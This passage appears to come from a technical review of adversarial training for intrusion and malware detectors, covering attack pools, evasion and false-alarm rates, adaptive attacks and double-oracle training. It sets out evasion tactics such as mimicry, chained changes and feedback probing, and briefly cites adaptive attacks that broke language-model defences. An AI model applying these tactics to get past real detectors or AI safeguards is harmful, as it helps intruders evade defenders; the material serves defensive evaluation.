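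Chen, Gungor and colleagues describe SAGE as stable under these tests because the average over all nine attacks fell by only 1.2 to 5.5 points, but that average obscures a large drop on one attack. The 35.25-point fall on DeepFool accounts for the entire 3.9-point drop in the WUSTL-IIoT average when DeepFool was withheld along with the other two attacks. An attacker who knew about this weakness would use DeepFool every time and face a detector with a score of 1.0%, not 57.8%.

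#### AMDS: the unseen changes were also larger

The AMDS result comes from a baseline, an ensemble trained on half clean data and half data altered by PGD. Olukola and Rahimi used examples of the attacks to set the main system's weights, so none of the attacks were unseen for that system.

The PGD-trained baseline's accuracy was 96.5% under PGD but only 53.4% when random noise altered every feature and 48.9% when every feature shifted by a fixed amount. The same ensemble without adversarial training scored 95.9%, 54.5% and 49.1%, so PGD training had hardly any effect on accuracy under any of the three attacks. Because it added so little protection against PGD itself, the low scores on the other two attacks are little evidence that PGD training fails to generalise.

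The attacks also differed in size. PGD could move each feature by at most 2% of a standard deviation, while the constant shift moved it by 5%. Some of the damage may come from the larger change rather than the new type of attack. A fairer test would give both attacks the same limit.

AMDS checks for three warning signs: uncertain predictions, disagreement between its six classifiers, and features far from those of normal traffic. It reached 83.8% accuracy under noise and 55.2% under the constant shift. Over all seven attacks, its accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 80.3% for the PGD-trained ensemble. However, it lowered accuracy on clean traffic by three points, and on UNSW-NB15 it did no better than an ordinary ensemble (52.7% against 52.9%).

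AMDS's ability to recognise altered traffic is also in doubt. Olukola and Rahimi set the detection threshold to flag 10% of clean traffic, but in one of their tests AMDS flagged only 2.4% of FGSM flows and 1.8% of PGD flows. Flagging flows at random at the same rate would have caught 10% of each. This may be because an early check lets confident predictions through without further inspection.

#### Layer-wise regularisation: a weak attack and a reversed penalty

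Nasir and colleagues add a penalty to PGD training that is meant to strengthen the most vulnerable layers of a small network. On UNSW-NB15, their method reached 33.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 28.7% for their adversarially trained baseline and 8.9% for ordinary training. All three were about 95% accurate on unaltered records. The best detector therefore still misclassified about two thirds of the records altered by PGD, although it had trained on that attack.

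Their PGD was also weak for the limit they set. It could change a feature by up to 0.3, but it started from a random point and took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move only 0.1 from its starting point. A search that started at −0.3 would stop at −0.2, even if the worst value were +0.3. FGSM moves the full 0.3 in one step, which may be why the unseen attack did slightly more damage than the seen one.

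The penalty itself appears to work backwards. Write $V_l$ for the relative change in layer $l$'s output under attack and $w_l$ for that layer's weight. Training adds

$$0.3\sum_l w_l V_l$$

to the loss, and it adjusts the weights as well as the network to make the total as small as possible. The easiest way to reduce this sum is to make the weights negative. They started at 1 and ended at about −19.3 and −19.1, and with a negative weight, a layer lowers the loss by changing more under attack. Nasir and colleagues interpret the negative weights as stronger protection. In the weighted objective for a pool, by contrast, the weights move to increase the loss. The method's gain over the baseline may still be real, but this penalty is an unlikely cause.

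### What the datasets can show

Four of the six studies use UNSW-NB15, a 2015 dataset whose benign and malicious activity came from a traffic generator in a laboratory. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 comes from a staged exercise in which 50 machines attacked a network of 420 computers and 30 servers. NF-UQ-NIDS is broader, but it converts earlier datasets into a common format and adds no new traffic. A method that scores well on these datasets can separate the attacks of that time from the benign traffic of those test networks. An operator in 2026 has different applications and users, and more encrypted traffic.

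Some types of attack are too rare in the data to measure. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has 16.8 million flows but only 87 of SQL injection, in which an attacker sends database commands through a web form. Alatawi's data include 35 records of worms, which leaves about seven for testing, so one record changes the detection rate for worms by about 14 percentage points. Such categories barely affect a total over all malicious traffic, even though a defender may care about them most.

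Nearly all the altered examples exist only as features. Zhang and colleagues enforced the most detailed rules, but they too changed the computed features rather than sending packets. Alatawi says that the study measures sensitivity to changed features, not whether anyone could produce the traffic. Some of the records could probably not occur in real traffic, which can make an undefended detector look worse than it is and a defence look better than it is.

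PCA makes the problem harder to check because a small change to one of the 16 combinations in the 2019 study means changing many of the original features at once, including some that an attacker can't control.

SAGE's developers trained and tested its selector on altered flows made from the same set of test records, using one attack strength for training and three others for testing. The selector may therefore have learned which defence suits particular records, and its scores on entirely new traffic could be lower.

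Most of these tests also use attacks designed without regard to the defence. Alatawi, for example, used the same altered records against every detector, protected or not. Attacks designed by someone who has studied the defended detector are a harder test.

### False alarms on a real network

The share of malicious traffic in a test set affects how useful a detector appears. More than half of the records in the 2019 study were malicious. On a working network, fewer than one flow in a thousand may be malicious, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alerts than real ones.

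If a network carries 1,000,000 benign flows a day, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% raises 1,000 false alerts a day. If adversarial training increases the rate to 0.5%, the detector raises 5,000. At one minute per alert, checking the extra 4,000 takes about 67 hours of work each day.

Adversarial training may add few detections relative to the false alerts it causes. If it raises the number of malicious flows caught from 80 to 95, each extra detection comes with about 267 more false alerts, and the share of alerts that are real falls from 7.4% to 1.9%. Analysts who find that about 98 of every 100 alerts are false may start to ignore them, which would make the 15 extra detections of little use.

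The rates in the published experiments are much higher than 0.5%. The table applies some of them to the same network.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Example before adversarial training | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Example after adversarial training | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| BGA-trained, 28 features | 3.7% | 37,000 |
| Undefended, 28 features | 5.9% | 59,000 |
| BGA-trained, with PCA | 10.4% | 104,000 |

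The BGA-trained detector with PCA had the lowest evasion rate in the 2019 study, at 2.9 to 3.0%. About 92% of its alerts would be correct on that study's mixture of traffic. On the network in the example, with the same error rates, it would catch 97 of the 100 malicious flows but raise 104,000 false alerts, so fewer than one alert in a thousand would be correct.

Adversarial training doesn't always increase false alarms. With 28 features, training on BGA reduced the false-alarm rate from 5.9% to 3.7%. But a detector can lower its evasion rate by flagging more traffic, so an evasion rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Alatawi's final ensemble has a balanced accuracy of 98%, which is the share of records it labels correctly in each class, averaged across the three classes. Its false-alarm rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 6%, or up to 60,000 false alarms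 a day in the example.

Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate would be more useful. The developer would set each detector's threshold to flag, say, 0.1% of benign traffic from the network it will protect, and then measure evasion under seen and held-out generators. Estimating a rate that low takes a lot of benign traffic. Abou Khamis and colleagues set aside 14,800 benign records for validation and testing. At a rate of 0.1%, that many records would produce about 15 false alarms, and chance could easily make it 10 or 20.

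## How attackers find what the pool misses

A low evasion rate against the pool's own generators doesn't limit how large the coverage gap can be, so a developer has to test the finished detector with attacks from outside the pool. The weakest such test uses generators held out of training. A stronger test runs many attacks on each flow and counts the flow as evading if at least one succeeds. The strongest uses an adaptive attacker, who studies the trained detector and designs an attack against it.

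### Held-out generators

How much a developer learns from a held-out test depends on how much the held-out generator differs from the pool. In the invented cross-attack table for padding and timing, a detector trained on gradient padding missed 8% of flows under GAN padding and 70% under mimicked timing. A developer who held out only GAN padding would think the protection carried over well. Holding out a whole family, such as every generator that changes timing, gives a better idea of how the detector would handle a new kind of attack.

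The developer also has to avoid using the generator's results to make decisions about the model. If the developer sees the 70%, adjusts the model and tests it again on mimicked timing, that generator has influenced the model even though no gradient step used its outputs. The final test then needs another generator that nobody has looked at.

A high evasion rate under a held-out generator proves that a gap exists, but a low rate is weaker evidence that there is none, because the test covers only one of the attacks an intruder could choose.

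### The union evasion rate

Suppose a developer applies three attacks to each of 1,000 malicious flows, and each attack gets 100 flows past the detector. The average evasion rate is 10%, but the union evasion rate depends on whether the attacks succeed on the same flows.

| Overlap between the attacks | Flows that evade under at least one | Union evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed on the same flows | 100 | 10% |
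| Each succeeds independently of the others | 271 | 27.1% |
| No flow evades under more than one | 300 | 30% |

For any list of attacks with evasion rates $e_1,\dots,e_K$, the union rate $e_\cup$ satisfies

$$\max_k e_k\;\le\;e_\cup\;\le\;\min\Big(1,\sum_k e_k\Big).$$

The gap between these bounds widens as the list grows. If twenty attacks each have an evasion rate of 5%, the share of flows that evade detection under at least one of them can be anywhere from 5% to 100%. To find the actual share, the developer has to record the outcome of every attack on every flow. Most papers publish only one rate per attack, so their readers can work out only the bounds.

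The union rate describes an attacker who knows in advance which version of a flow will evade the detector, perhaps from trying them all on a private copy. An intruder who has to test them on the live network may raise two alerts before the third version gets through. One who must use the same attack on every flow achieves only the highest rate of any single attack. The union rate therefore overstates the threat from some intruders, but it still covers only attacks on the list. Adding an attack to the list can raise the rate but never lower it, so two detectors should be compared using the same list.

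### Adaptive attackers

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from papers at leading machine-learning conferences, even though the defences' developers had already tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy worked against every defence, and each attack had to be tailored. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reported the same pattern for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where adaptive attacks broke defences that had done well on fixed sets of attacks.

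An adaptive evaluator of a pool-trained detector would start from the list of generators and look for what none of them changes. The evaluator would also check whether an attack failed because the detector is robust or because the search was poor. The search was probably poor if the evasion rate was still climbing when it ended, or if a gradient-free attack outperformed a gradient attack with the same limits, since gradients should provide extra information. With no limit on the changes, an attacker could turn a malicious record into a copy of a benign one, so the evasion rate should approach 100%. If it doesn't, the search is missing changes that would evade the detector.

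An adaptive test has no natural stopping point. If the evaluator finds no successful attack, the developer learns only that this evaluator found none in the time available, so the result means little unless the developer also reports how much effort the evaluator made.

### Max-rule training against 26 attacks

Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, trained malware detectors with the max rule and then tested them on many attacks outside the pool. They used Android apps from two collections, Drebin (5,615 malicious and 42,333 benign) and Androzoo (15,467 malicious and 91,295 benign). The detectors represented each app by 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. Attackers could add many of these features and hide some, whereas Al-Dujaili and colleagues had allowed only additions.

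The pool contained four versions of PGD. Three took steps suited to the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, and the fourth used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its own step sizes. Training combined the loss on the unaltered apps with the highest of the four losses under attack. For comparison, Li and Li trained an ordinary detector, one trained against rFGSM alone, and one trained against PGD with Adam alone.

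They then attacked 800 malicious apps in 26 ways. Ten used gradients, four were gradient-free, five disguised the app's code with standard obfuscation, four came from attacks on other detectors, and three combined several attacks. The table shows the percentage of malicious apps that each detector caught. The single-attack columns show the better of the two detectors' results in each row.

| Attack | Drebin, ordinary | Drebin, single attack | Drebin, max rule | Androzoo, ordinary | Androzoo, single attack | Androzoo, max rule |
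|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 97.3 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| PGD, $\ell_1$ | 0.0 | 49.0 | 90.1 | 22.6 | 37.9 | 89.9 |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0 | 74.1 | 72.4 | 22.6 | 97.8 | 52.4 |
| Mimicry with 30 benign apps | 10.6 | 62.1 | 80.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 22.9 |
| Gradient attack that also seeks resemblance to benign apps | 0.0 | 78.1 | 70.1 | 1.1 | 10.4 | 30.6 |
| Strongest of the four PGD attacks | 0.0 | 45.0 | 71.1 | 22.6 | 37.3 | 42.3 |
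| The same, repeated | 0.0 | 22.8 | 65.1 | 22.6 | 36.0 | 29.8 |
| Repeated, with the resemblance attack added | 0.0 | 14.9 | 63.1 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 19.1 |

On Drebin, the max-rule detector caught at least 90% of the malware under 19 of the 26 attacks and beat both single-attack detectors under most of them. Its protection extended well beyond the pool. Under the Grosse attack from the earlier malware experiment, it caught 92.0%, compared with at most 63.6% for single-attack training.

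Mimicry attacks, which alter malware to resemble benign apps and need no gradients, were much harder to stop. The max-rule detector caught 95.8% of the Drebin malware and 58.1% of the Androzoo malware when the attacker had one benign app to imitate. When the attacker had 30 to choose from, it caught 80.4% and 22.9%. Li and Li suspect that the altered apps are distributed so much like benign ones that no learned detector could separate the two well. If they are right, adding mimicry to the pool would mainly produce more false alarms, at least until the detector had better features.

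The detector also did badly against the strongest of the attacks it had trained on. This may be because the $\ell_\infty$ attack took 100 steps during training but could take up to 1,000 of the same size in the tests. Li and Li think the shorter search failed to find good enough examples. A pool can therefore miss attacks that its own members would have found with more computation. On Androzoo, the detector trained on rFGSM alone caught 97.8% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, compared with 52.4% for the one trained with the max rule. Li and Li attribute the difference to dividing the training among four attacks.

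Detection fell further when the attacker ran all four attacks for up to five rounds, starting each round from the strongest result of the previous one. The max-rule detector's detection rate dropped from 71.1% to 65.1% on Drebin and from 42.3% to 29.8% on Androzoo. The better single-attack detector had a higher rate on Androzoo, at 36.0%.

The results also show how far the average success rate of several attacks can fall below the success rate of their union. Because these detectors use only two labels, the attack that picks the strongest of four succeeds whenever any of the four does, so its success rate is that of the union. The table gives the percentage of malware that the max-rule detector missed.

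| Dataset | Average of the four PGD attacks | Worst single attack | Union | Sum of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 11.2 | 27.6 | 28.9 | 44.9 |
| Androzoo | 21.9 | 47.6 | 57.8 | 87.7 |

The union is about 2.6 times the average on both datasets. On Drebin it is only slightly above the rate for the strongest single attack, $\ell_\infty$, so the other three attacks rarely succeeded where that one failed. Averaged over all 26 attacks, the detector missed about 28% of the Androzoo malware, but it missed 80.9% under the most damaging combination.

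Li and Li hoped that training several networks together would help, but the results were mixed. Under the repeated attack, one of their ensembles caught 38.3% of the Drebin malware, while a single max-rule network caught 65.1%. On Androzoo, the same ensemble design caught 59.6%, about twice as much as the single network.

#### False alarms and broken apps

The max-rule detector flagged many more benign apps than the ordinary detector did. Its false-alarm rate was 3.66% on Drebin, compared with 0.32% for the ordinary detector, and 2.13% on Androzoo, compared with 0.48%. But it missed less unaltered malware: 1.59% instead of 3.72% on Drebin, and 1.32% instead of 2.74% on Androzoo.

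Some of the max-rule detector's gain under attack may come from flagging more apps of every kind, since Li and Li didn't compare the detectors at equal false-alarm rates. But extra flagging can't easily explain the whole gain. The rFGSM-trained detector already had a false-alarm rate of 2.45% on Drebin, yet it caught only 30.1% of malware under the strongest of the four attacks, while the max-rule detector caught 71.1%.

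Li and Li also altered the 800 Drebin apps to fool one of their ensembles and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 70 antivirus scanners. About 99% of the original apps set off at least 24 scanners. Most of the altered apps set off fewer than 25, though none evaded every scanner. The changes barely affected detection by some well-known products, while others missed many of the altered apps.

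Many of those apps may no longer have worked. Li and Li tested ten of them and their originals on an emulator, and excluded two whose originals didn't run either. Of the other eight altered apps, three ran, two installed but didn't run, and three wouldn't install. Eight apps are too few for a reliable estimate, but the evasion rates evidently include some apps that would be useless to an attacker.

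### Building 576 attacks from interchangeable parts

The best-known attacks have many untried variants. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) recombines the components of eight common gradient-based attacks.

| Component | Choices |
|---|---|
| Loss or model output that guides the attack | 4 |
| Rule for weighting the influence of each feature | 3 |
| Norm that shapes each step | 3 |
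| Optimiser that takes the steps | 4 |
| Random starting point | Yes or no |
| Change of variables that keeps values within range | Yes or no |

The choices combine into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. Sheatsley and colleagues ran them on seven datasets, including NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, against ordinary models and models trained on PGD. The attacker had full access to the model in every test.

They ranked the attacks against what they call the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which takes the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 attacks produced at each budget. Joining these points gives the lower envelope of the accuracy curves, and an attack's score is the area between its own curve and the envelope. The invented example below has three attacks and three budgets. The figures are the model's accuracy in percent, and the last column adds up each attack's distance from the envelope.

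| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| B | 60 | 35 | 30 | 25 |
| C | 85 | 50 | 35 | 70 |
| Envelope | 60 | 35 | 5 | 0 |

B ranks first because it does well at two of the three budgets, although an attacker with a large budget would prefer A. In the experiments, no attack matched the envelope at every budget. Budgets could also include computing time, in which case a slow attack would have to do more damage to get the same rank.

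The envelope is less severe than a union over the same 576 attacks. At each budget, it uses one attack for the whole test set, but an attacker with all 576 could choose one for each input and do more damage than the envelope indicates.

#### How the familiar attacks ranked

On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues also ranked the attacks by a simpler measure, the smallest budget that brought the model's accuracy below 1%. Each norm had 192 attacks. Budgets run from 0 to 1, and a lower budget is better for the attacker.

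| Norm | Budget of the best attack | Familiar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ (number of pixels changed) | 0.10 | JSMA, about 30th, 0.17 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.12 | Carlini-Wagner, 69th, 0.24 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.22 | A self-adjusting PGD, 17th, 0.24; standard PGD, 49th, 0.29 |

The familiar attacks did well but were not the best. The difference was modest under $\ell_\infty$, but under $\ell_2$ the best attack needed half the budget of Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool reduced accuracy sharply with almost no change to the image, but never brought accuracy below 1%. Sheatsley and colleagues took this result as a reason to prefer the envelope, which compares attacks over the whole range of budgets.

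#### Which rankings carry over

An attack that ranks highly in one setting may rank poorly in another. Sheatsley and colleagues measured this with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated.

The $\ell_\infty$ rankings carried over almost perfectly between NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. The $\ell_0$ rankings also carried over well between most datasets, and the $\ell_2$ rankings moderately well, but the rankings on CIFAR-10 did not match those on any other dataset. Rankings carried over poorly from one norm to another, especially between $\ell_0$ and $\ell_\infty$. In network traffic, an $\ell_0$ attacker changes a few features a lot, while an $\ell_\infty$ attacker changes many features slightly.

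Adversarial training could also change how attacks ranked. In one MNIST comparison under $\ell_2$, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on the PGD-trained model. Yet of 1,690 comparisons between attack components, only 334 shifted by at least ten percentage points between ordinary and robust models. A minority of components was apparently enough to change much of the ranking.

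A developer who fills a pool with familiar attacks because they do well against undefended detectors may test the trained detector with attacks that are weak against it. It makes more sense to choose test attacks by their effect on the trained detector. A shortlist from one traffic dataset may be a good starting point for another if the norm stays the same, but it needs separate entries for attackers who change a few features and attackers who change many.

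These rankings don't show which attacks matter for real traffic, because Sheatsley and colleagues didn't enforce traffic rules and counted any wrong label as a success, including benign traffic labelled malicious. All 576 attacks also rely on gradients, so misleading gradients could weaken them all. Sheatsley and colleagues note a related limit of AutoAttack, whose fixed set of attacks may fail where an expert's adaptive attack would succeed.

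### A limited adaptive test on intrusion detection

In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) compared the max and average rules on intrusion detection and other security tasks. Their test included what they call an adaptive attack, which weights known attacks and searches for the weights that do the most damage to the detector. The attacks altered features rather than packets or files. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each detector resisted. The average covers the six individual attacks in the test.

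| Dataset | Max rule, average attack | Max rule, adaptive | Average rule, adaptive | Zhang and colleagues' rule, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 (network intrusions) | 82.8 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 98.2 |
| CICAndMal2017 (malware traffic) | 83.2 | 55.3 | 48.7 | 83.3 |
| Bodmas (malware) | 64.4 | 0.6 | 14.7 | 91.0 |
| TwitterSpam (spam links) | 76.8 | 45.3 | 38.7 | 82.3 |

On CICIDS2017, the max-rule detector resisted JSMA only 3.9% of the time. This failure is again hard to see in the average, because the detector resisted the other five attacks more than 98% of the time.

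For every dataset and training rule, the adaptive attack's result equals the lowest of the six individual results, so searching over weights did no more damage than choosing the strongest of the six attacks. The adaptive attack is a useful check, but it is a weaker test than a union evasion rate and much weaker than the 2020 study of thirteen defences, which designed a new attack for each defence.

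The JSMA result is also puzzling, because Zhang and colleagues appear to have included JSMA in the training pool. A max rule that kept rerunning its attacks should have switched to JSMA once the other five stopped working. The cause may be the training procedure, which might have used adversarial examples generated in advance, rather than the rule itself.

Their own training rule chooses weights to maximise the share of inputs the detector gets right under every attack in the pool. This is a sensible target, equivalent to minimising the union evasion rate. However, they tested the detector mostly on attacks it was trained against, so the rule's lead is evidence about the pool risk and doesn't show how the detector would fare against a new attack.

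### Ways around a pool

An attacker can find inputs the pool misses by pursuing a different objective from its generators. Most generators are designed to raise the detector's loss, and the outputs of several such generators may share the same traces. An attacker who instead tries to make malicious traffic resemble benign traffic can reach quite different inputs, as the mimicry results on Android malware illustrate.

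Attackers can also chain changes that the pool applies one at a time. If one generator pads packets and another slows the transfer, under the max rule the model trains on the more damaging of the two and never on a flow with both changes. A pool of five generators yields five versions of a flow, but applying up to three different generators in sequence yields as many as 85, counting different orders separately. Li and Li's repeated attack and Tramèr and Boneh's mixtures of image changes both did more damage than single attacks.

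A third weakness lies in features that no generator changes. Training makes the detector rely less on the features that the pool manipulates, and it may then rely more on the rest. If an attacker can easily change some of those, training has only shifted the weakness to different features. In the stolen-file example, if the pool only pads and delays a flow, the detector could still depend on the total size of each transfer, which an attacker can reduce by splitting the files across several connections.

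Li and Li found some evidence that a hardened detector tends to use less informative features. Their combined attack often changed 8 of the 20 features that mattered most to one of their ensembles. The fifth most important feature was the presence of a common advertising component, which is weak evidence either way about whether an app is malicious. Using less informative features could also explain some of a hardened detector's false alarms.

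Finally, a deployed detector gives an attacker feedback that no fixed pool can account for. Even an outsider may learn something from whether a connection succeeds. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, reported that an attack guided by indirect feedback cut an intrusion detector's accuracy from 99.25% to 48%. They describe no adversarial training for that detector, so the result illustrates how feedback can help an attacker but doesn't show that a pool-trained detector would fail the same way.

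Defenders can reduce this feedback, for instance by limiting repeated attempts or watching for series of similar flows. This would make the union evasion rate harder for an attacker to achieve, because every failed version risks discovery, but it would not stop an attack that works on the first attempt.

### Do real intruders search this hard?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that attackers of working machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics. They draw on industry case studies and recommend that researchers consider how much money and effort an attack takes. An intruder wants access or data, and has little reason to build a substitute detector if changing a tool's default settings is enough. On this view, a pool could leave most of the allowed set uncovered and still protect against nearly everything intruders do.

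The argument supports a pool of easy, plausible changes such as padding, delays and imitation of common applications. It gives much less support to a pool made up entirely of gradient attacks, because a simple tactic may lie outside that pool too. Li and Li, for example, disguised malware with an existing obfuscation tool that needs no knowledge of the detector. On Drebin, the max-rule detector still caught at least 98% of the apps under every technique. On Androzoo, it caught 48.3% when the tool combined all four of its techniques, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary detector. All the results for that combined test match whole numbers out of 29, so it may have covered only 29 apps, and the true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower. Even so, the pool of four strong gradient attacks did not reliably cover a tactic that needs no gradients.

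How much the gap matters depends on the share of real evasion attempts that use the pool's methods. Suppose detector A misses 5% of attempts that use these methods and 80% of the others, while detector B misses 15% of both. If at least 87% of all attempts use the pool's methods, A misses fewer overall. A misses 8.8% of all attempts when that share is 95%, but 27.5% when it is 70%, which makes B clearly the better choice at 70%.

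To estimate the share of intrusion attempts that no generator in the pool could produce, a defender needs intrusions that the detector missed but that were found another way, such as through records from the affected computers or a later forensic investigation. For each one, an analyst would check whether any generator in the pool could have produced the traffic. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if the pool could have produced all of 60 missed intrusions, the true share of missed intrusions outside its reach could still be about 5%. Ruling out a share above 1% would take about 300. The defender would also need the detector's miss rates for attempts inside and outside the pool's reach, because those outside are more likely to be missed and so are overrepresented in the sample.

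Past incidents may not predict what attackers do once the detector is in use, because intruders who relied on padding have a reason to try something else when it stops working. A defender should repeat the count after deployment to see whether the share of attempts outside the pool grows.

Testers can supply the other half of the evidence by measuring how long it takes to get past the detector. They would have the same access as a realistic intruder, and their attacks would have to work on real packets. A pool of plausible attacks may be enough for most networks if skilled testers need months, but if they need only an afternoon, the defender can't count on intruders to keep using methods that fail. Testers also have to repeat the measurement when new tools appear, because an attack that took an expert weeks to develop may take the next person minutes to run.

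## Adding new attacks to the pool

A defender who discovers an attack outside the pool can add it and train again. A defender who keeps doing this must decide how to search for new attacks, how much weight to give the old ones and when to stop. In theory, the double oracle method, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003 for solving large games, specifies all three precisely.

### The double oracle method

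The defender keeps a list of detectors and a list of attacks, both short at first, and repeats these steps:

1. Test every listed detector against every listed attack, and solve the resulting game. The solution is one set of probabilities for choosing a detector and another for choosing an attack.
2. Search all possible attacks, listed or not, for the one that most often evades the detector mix.
3. Add that attack, solve the game again, and train a new detector to do as well as possible against the new attack mix.
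4. Add the detector and return to step 1. Stop when neither search finds an improvement.

Each side has an oracle, a procedure that returns the best response to the other side's mix. The minimax theorem guarantees that step 1 has a solution, and a linear program finds it quickly because the lists are short. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) analyses a version in which both oracles respond to the same solution. That version does the work in a different order but uses the same stopping rule.

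### Two detectors and a new attack

Suppose a defender has detectors D1 and D2 and knows attacks A and B. The table gives made-up evasion rates in percent, including rates for an attack and a detector that appear later.

| Detector | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 5 | 40 | 60 |
| D2 | 40 | 5 | 60 |
| D3 | 35 | 35 | 10 |

An attacker who knows that the defender uses D1 picks B and evades 40% of the time, and A evades D2 just as often. If the defender chooses for each flow between D1 and D2 at random with equal probability, each attack evades 22.5% of the time.

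The attack search now finds C, which evades each detector 60% of the time and therefore evades any mix of them at the same rate. The defender's estimate of the worst case was 37.5 points too low. With C in the pool, the attacker has no reason to use any other attack, so the solution puts all the attack weight on C and the evasion rate is 60%.

The defender trains D3 against that solution, which means against C alone. D3 cuts C's evasion rate to 10% but misses 35% of flows under A and B, because its training included neither. Solving the game with all three detectors gives D1 and D2 a probability of 20% each and D3 60%. Attack A then evades at a rate of

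$$0.2\times5+0.2\times40+0.6\times35=30\%,$$

and B and C evade at the same rate. The attacker's best mix is 40% A, 40% B and 20% C, which gets 30% of flows past each detector. Using D3 alone would let A or B through 35% of the time, so keeping the older detectors saves five points.

The next round starts from these two mixes. Suppose the best new attack evades the detector mix 33% of the time, and the best new detector misses 28% of flows under the attack mix. If both searches are exact, no defence can keep every attack's evasion rate below 28%, and the current mix keeps them all at or below 33%. The value of the full game lies between these numbers, so the defender can stop if a gain of at most five points isn't worth another round.

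These rates apply when the attacker makes a single attempt and doesn't know which detector will examine the flow. If each try had an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker with three tries would get through about 66% of the time. An attacker who can choose between A, B and C for each flow may also do better than 30%, unless the defender adds that way of choosing to the pool as a separate attack.

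### When the loop reaches an equilibrium

With finitely many possible attacks and detectors and two exact oracles, the method always ends in an exact equilibrium. Every round before the last adds at least one new attack or detector, so the method must eventually stop. It stops when neither oracle can improve on the current solution, which means that neither side has a better option anywhere in the full game.

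A finite number of rounds can still be far too many. Zhang and Sandholm prove this with a game in which two players each pick a number from 0 to $n-1$. The higher number wins one point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. Both players should pick $n-1$. But the best response to a list that stops at 7 is 8, and then 9, so the method works up to $n-1$ one number at a time. A game in which players choose 20 binary digits one at a time has about a million possible numbers, and the expected number of rounds from a random start is proportional to that count.

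A padding attack could produce a similar climb if each new attack adds slightly more padding than the detector has seen and each new detector learns to handle only that amount. Zhang and Sandholm note that the method usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds in practice, even in very large games.

The stronger assumption is that the oracles are exact. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves that if each response is within some $\varepsilon$ of the best one, the method still reaches an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, in which neither side could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its choice. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) gives a similar guarantee for games with infinitely many options, such as those where an attacker can choose a delay of any length, but its method computes the best responses exactly.

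If the attack search always comes within ten percentage points of the best attack's evasion rate and finds nothing above 30%, the true worst case is at most 40%. PGD and GANs have no such guarantee. In the example, a search that missed C would have ended the process in the first round with a reported worst case of 22.5%, although C evades 60% of the time. With an approximate search, the defender therefore can't conclude from the loop ending that no better attack exists, because the loop also ends when the search fails to find one.

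### Fictitious play

Fictitious play is an older method in which each side responds to the other's whole history, with equal weight on every past choice. It doesn't solve a game in each round. For the three detectors in the example, equal weights would let C through 43.3% of the time, compared with 30% for the solved mix. Later rounds would correct this by adding more detectors trained against C, so fictitious play may need more rounds to reach a similar result.

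*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) applied fictitious play to image classifiers. The attacker looks for a single change that raises the classifier's loss when added to every image. In each round, the attacker finds the change that does the most damage on average to all past classifiers, and the defender trains a classifier on the original images and all past altered versions. Each attack is a single image, so storing it takes little memory. In a traffic pool, the closest equivalent is a fixed transformation.

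The full method ends with a random choice among all the classifiers, so the defender would have to keep them all in memory. Pérolat and colleagues instead train one classifier on an average of the losses from every round so far. This average favours old data, because the original images appear in every round's loss, while the newest change appears in only one. After two changes have been found, the original images get 71% of the weight, the first change 21% and the second 8%. These weights protect against forgetting but make the classifier slow to respond to a new attack.

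After each round, they tested the classifier on a change computed against it but not yet used in training, a harder test than repeating old attacks. On CIFAR10, where each pixel could change by up to 16 of its 256 levels, their classifier was more accurate under attack than one with ordinary training or one trained on PGD, which showed no robustness to these changes. On CIFAR100, with a limit of 8 levels, accuracy under attack almost matched clean accuracy. The method also helped against circular patches with a diameter of 40% of the image on CIFAR100 and 50% on ImageNet.

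None of the comparisons included a classifier trained only on the newest universal change, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from also training on older ones. Pérolat and colleagues ruled out standard adversarial training on universal changes because it would need a new one for every batch, and finding one takes several orders of magnitude longer than attacking a single image.

### Populations of attackers and detectors

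In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks that alter what the agent observes or how its environment behaves. An agent trained against a single adversary may learn to resist only the kinds of attack that adversary uses, which is a reason to keep a population of adversaries.

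Policy space response oracles (PSRO) builds such populations on both sides. It follows the double oracle steps but uses reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses (*A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games*, 2023). Zhang and Sandholm credit PSRO variants with successes in the video game StarCraft and in Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. For a traffic detector, the attack population could be several GANs, each trained against the detector mix from a different round.

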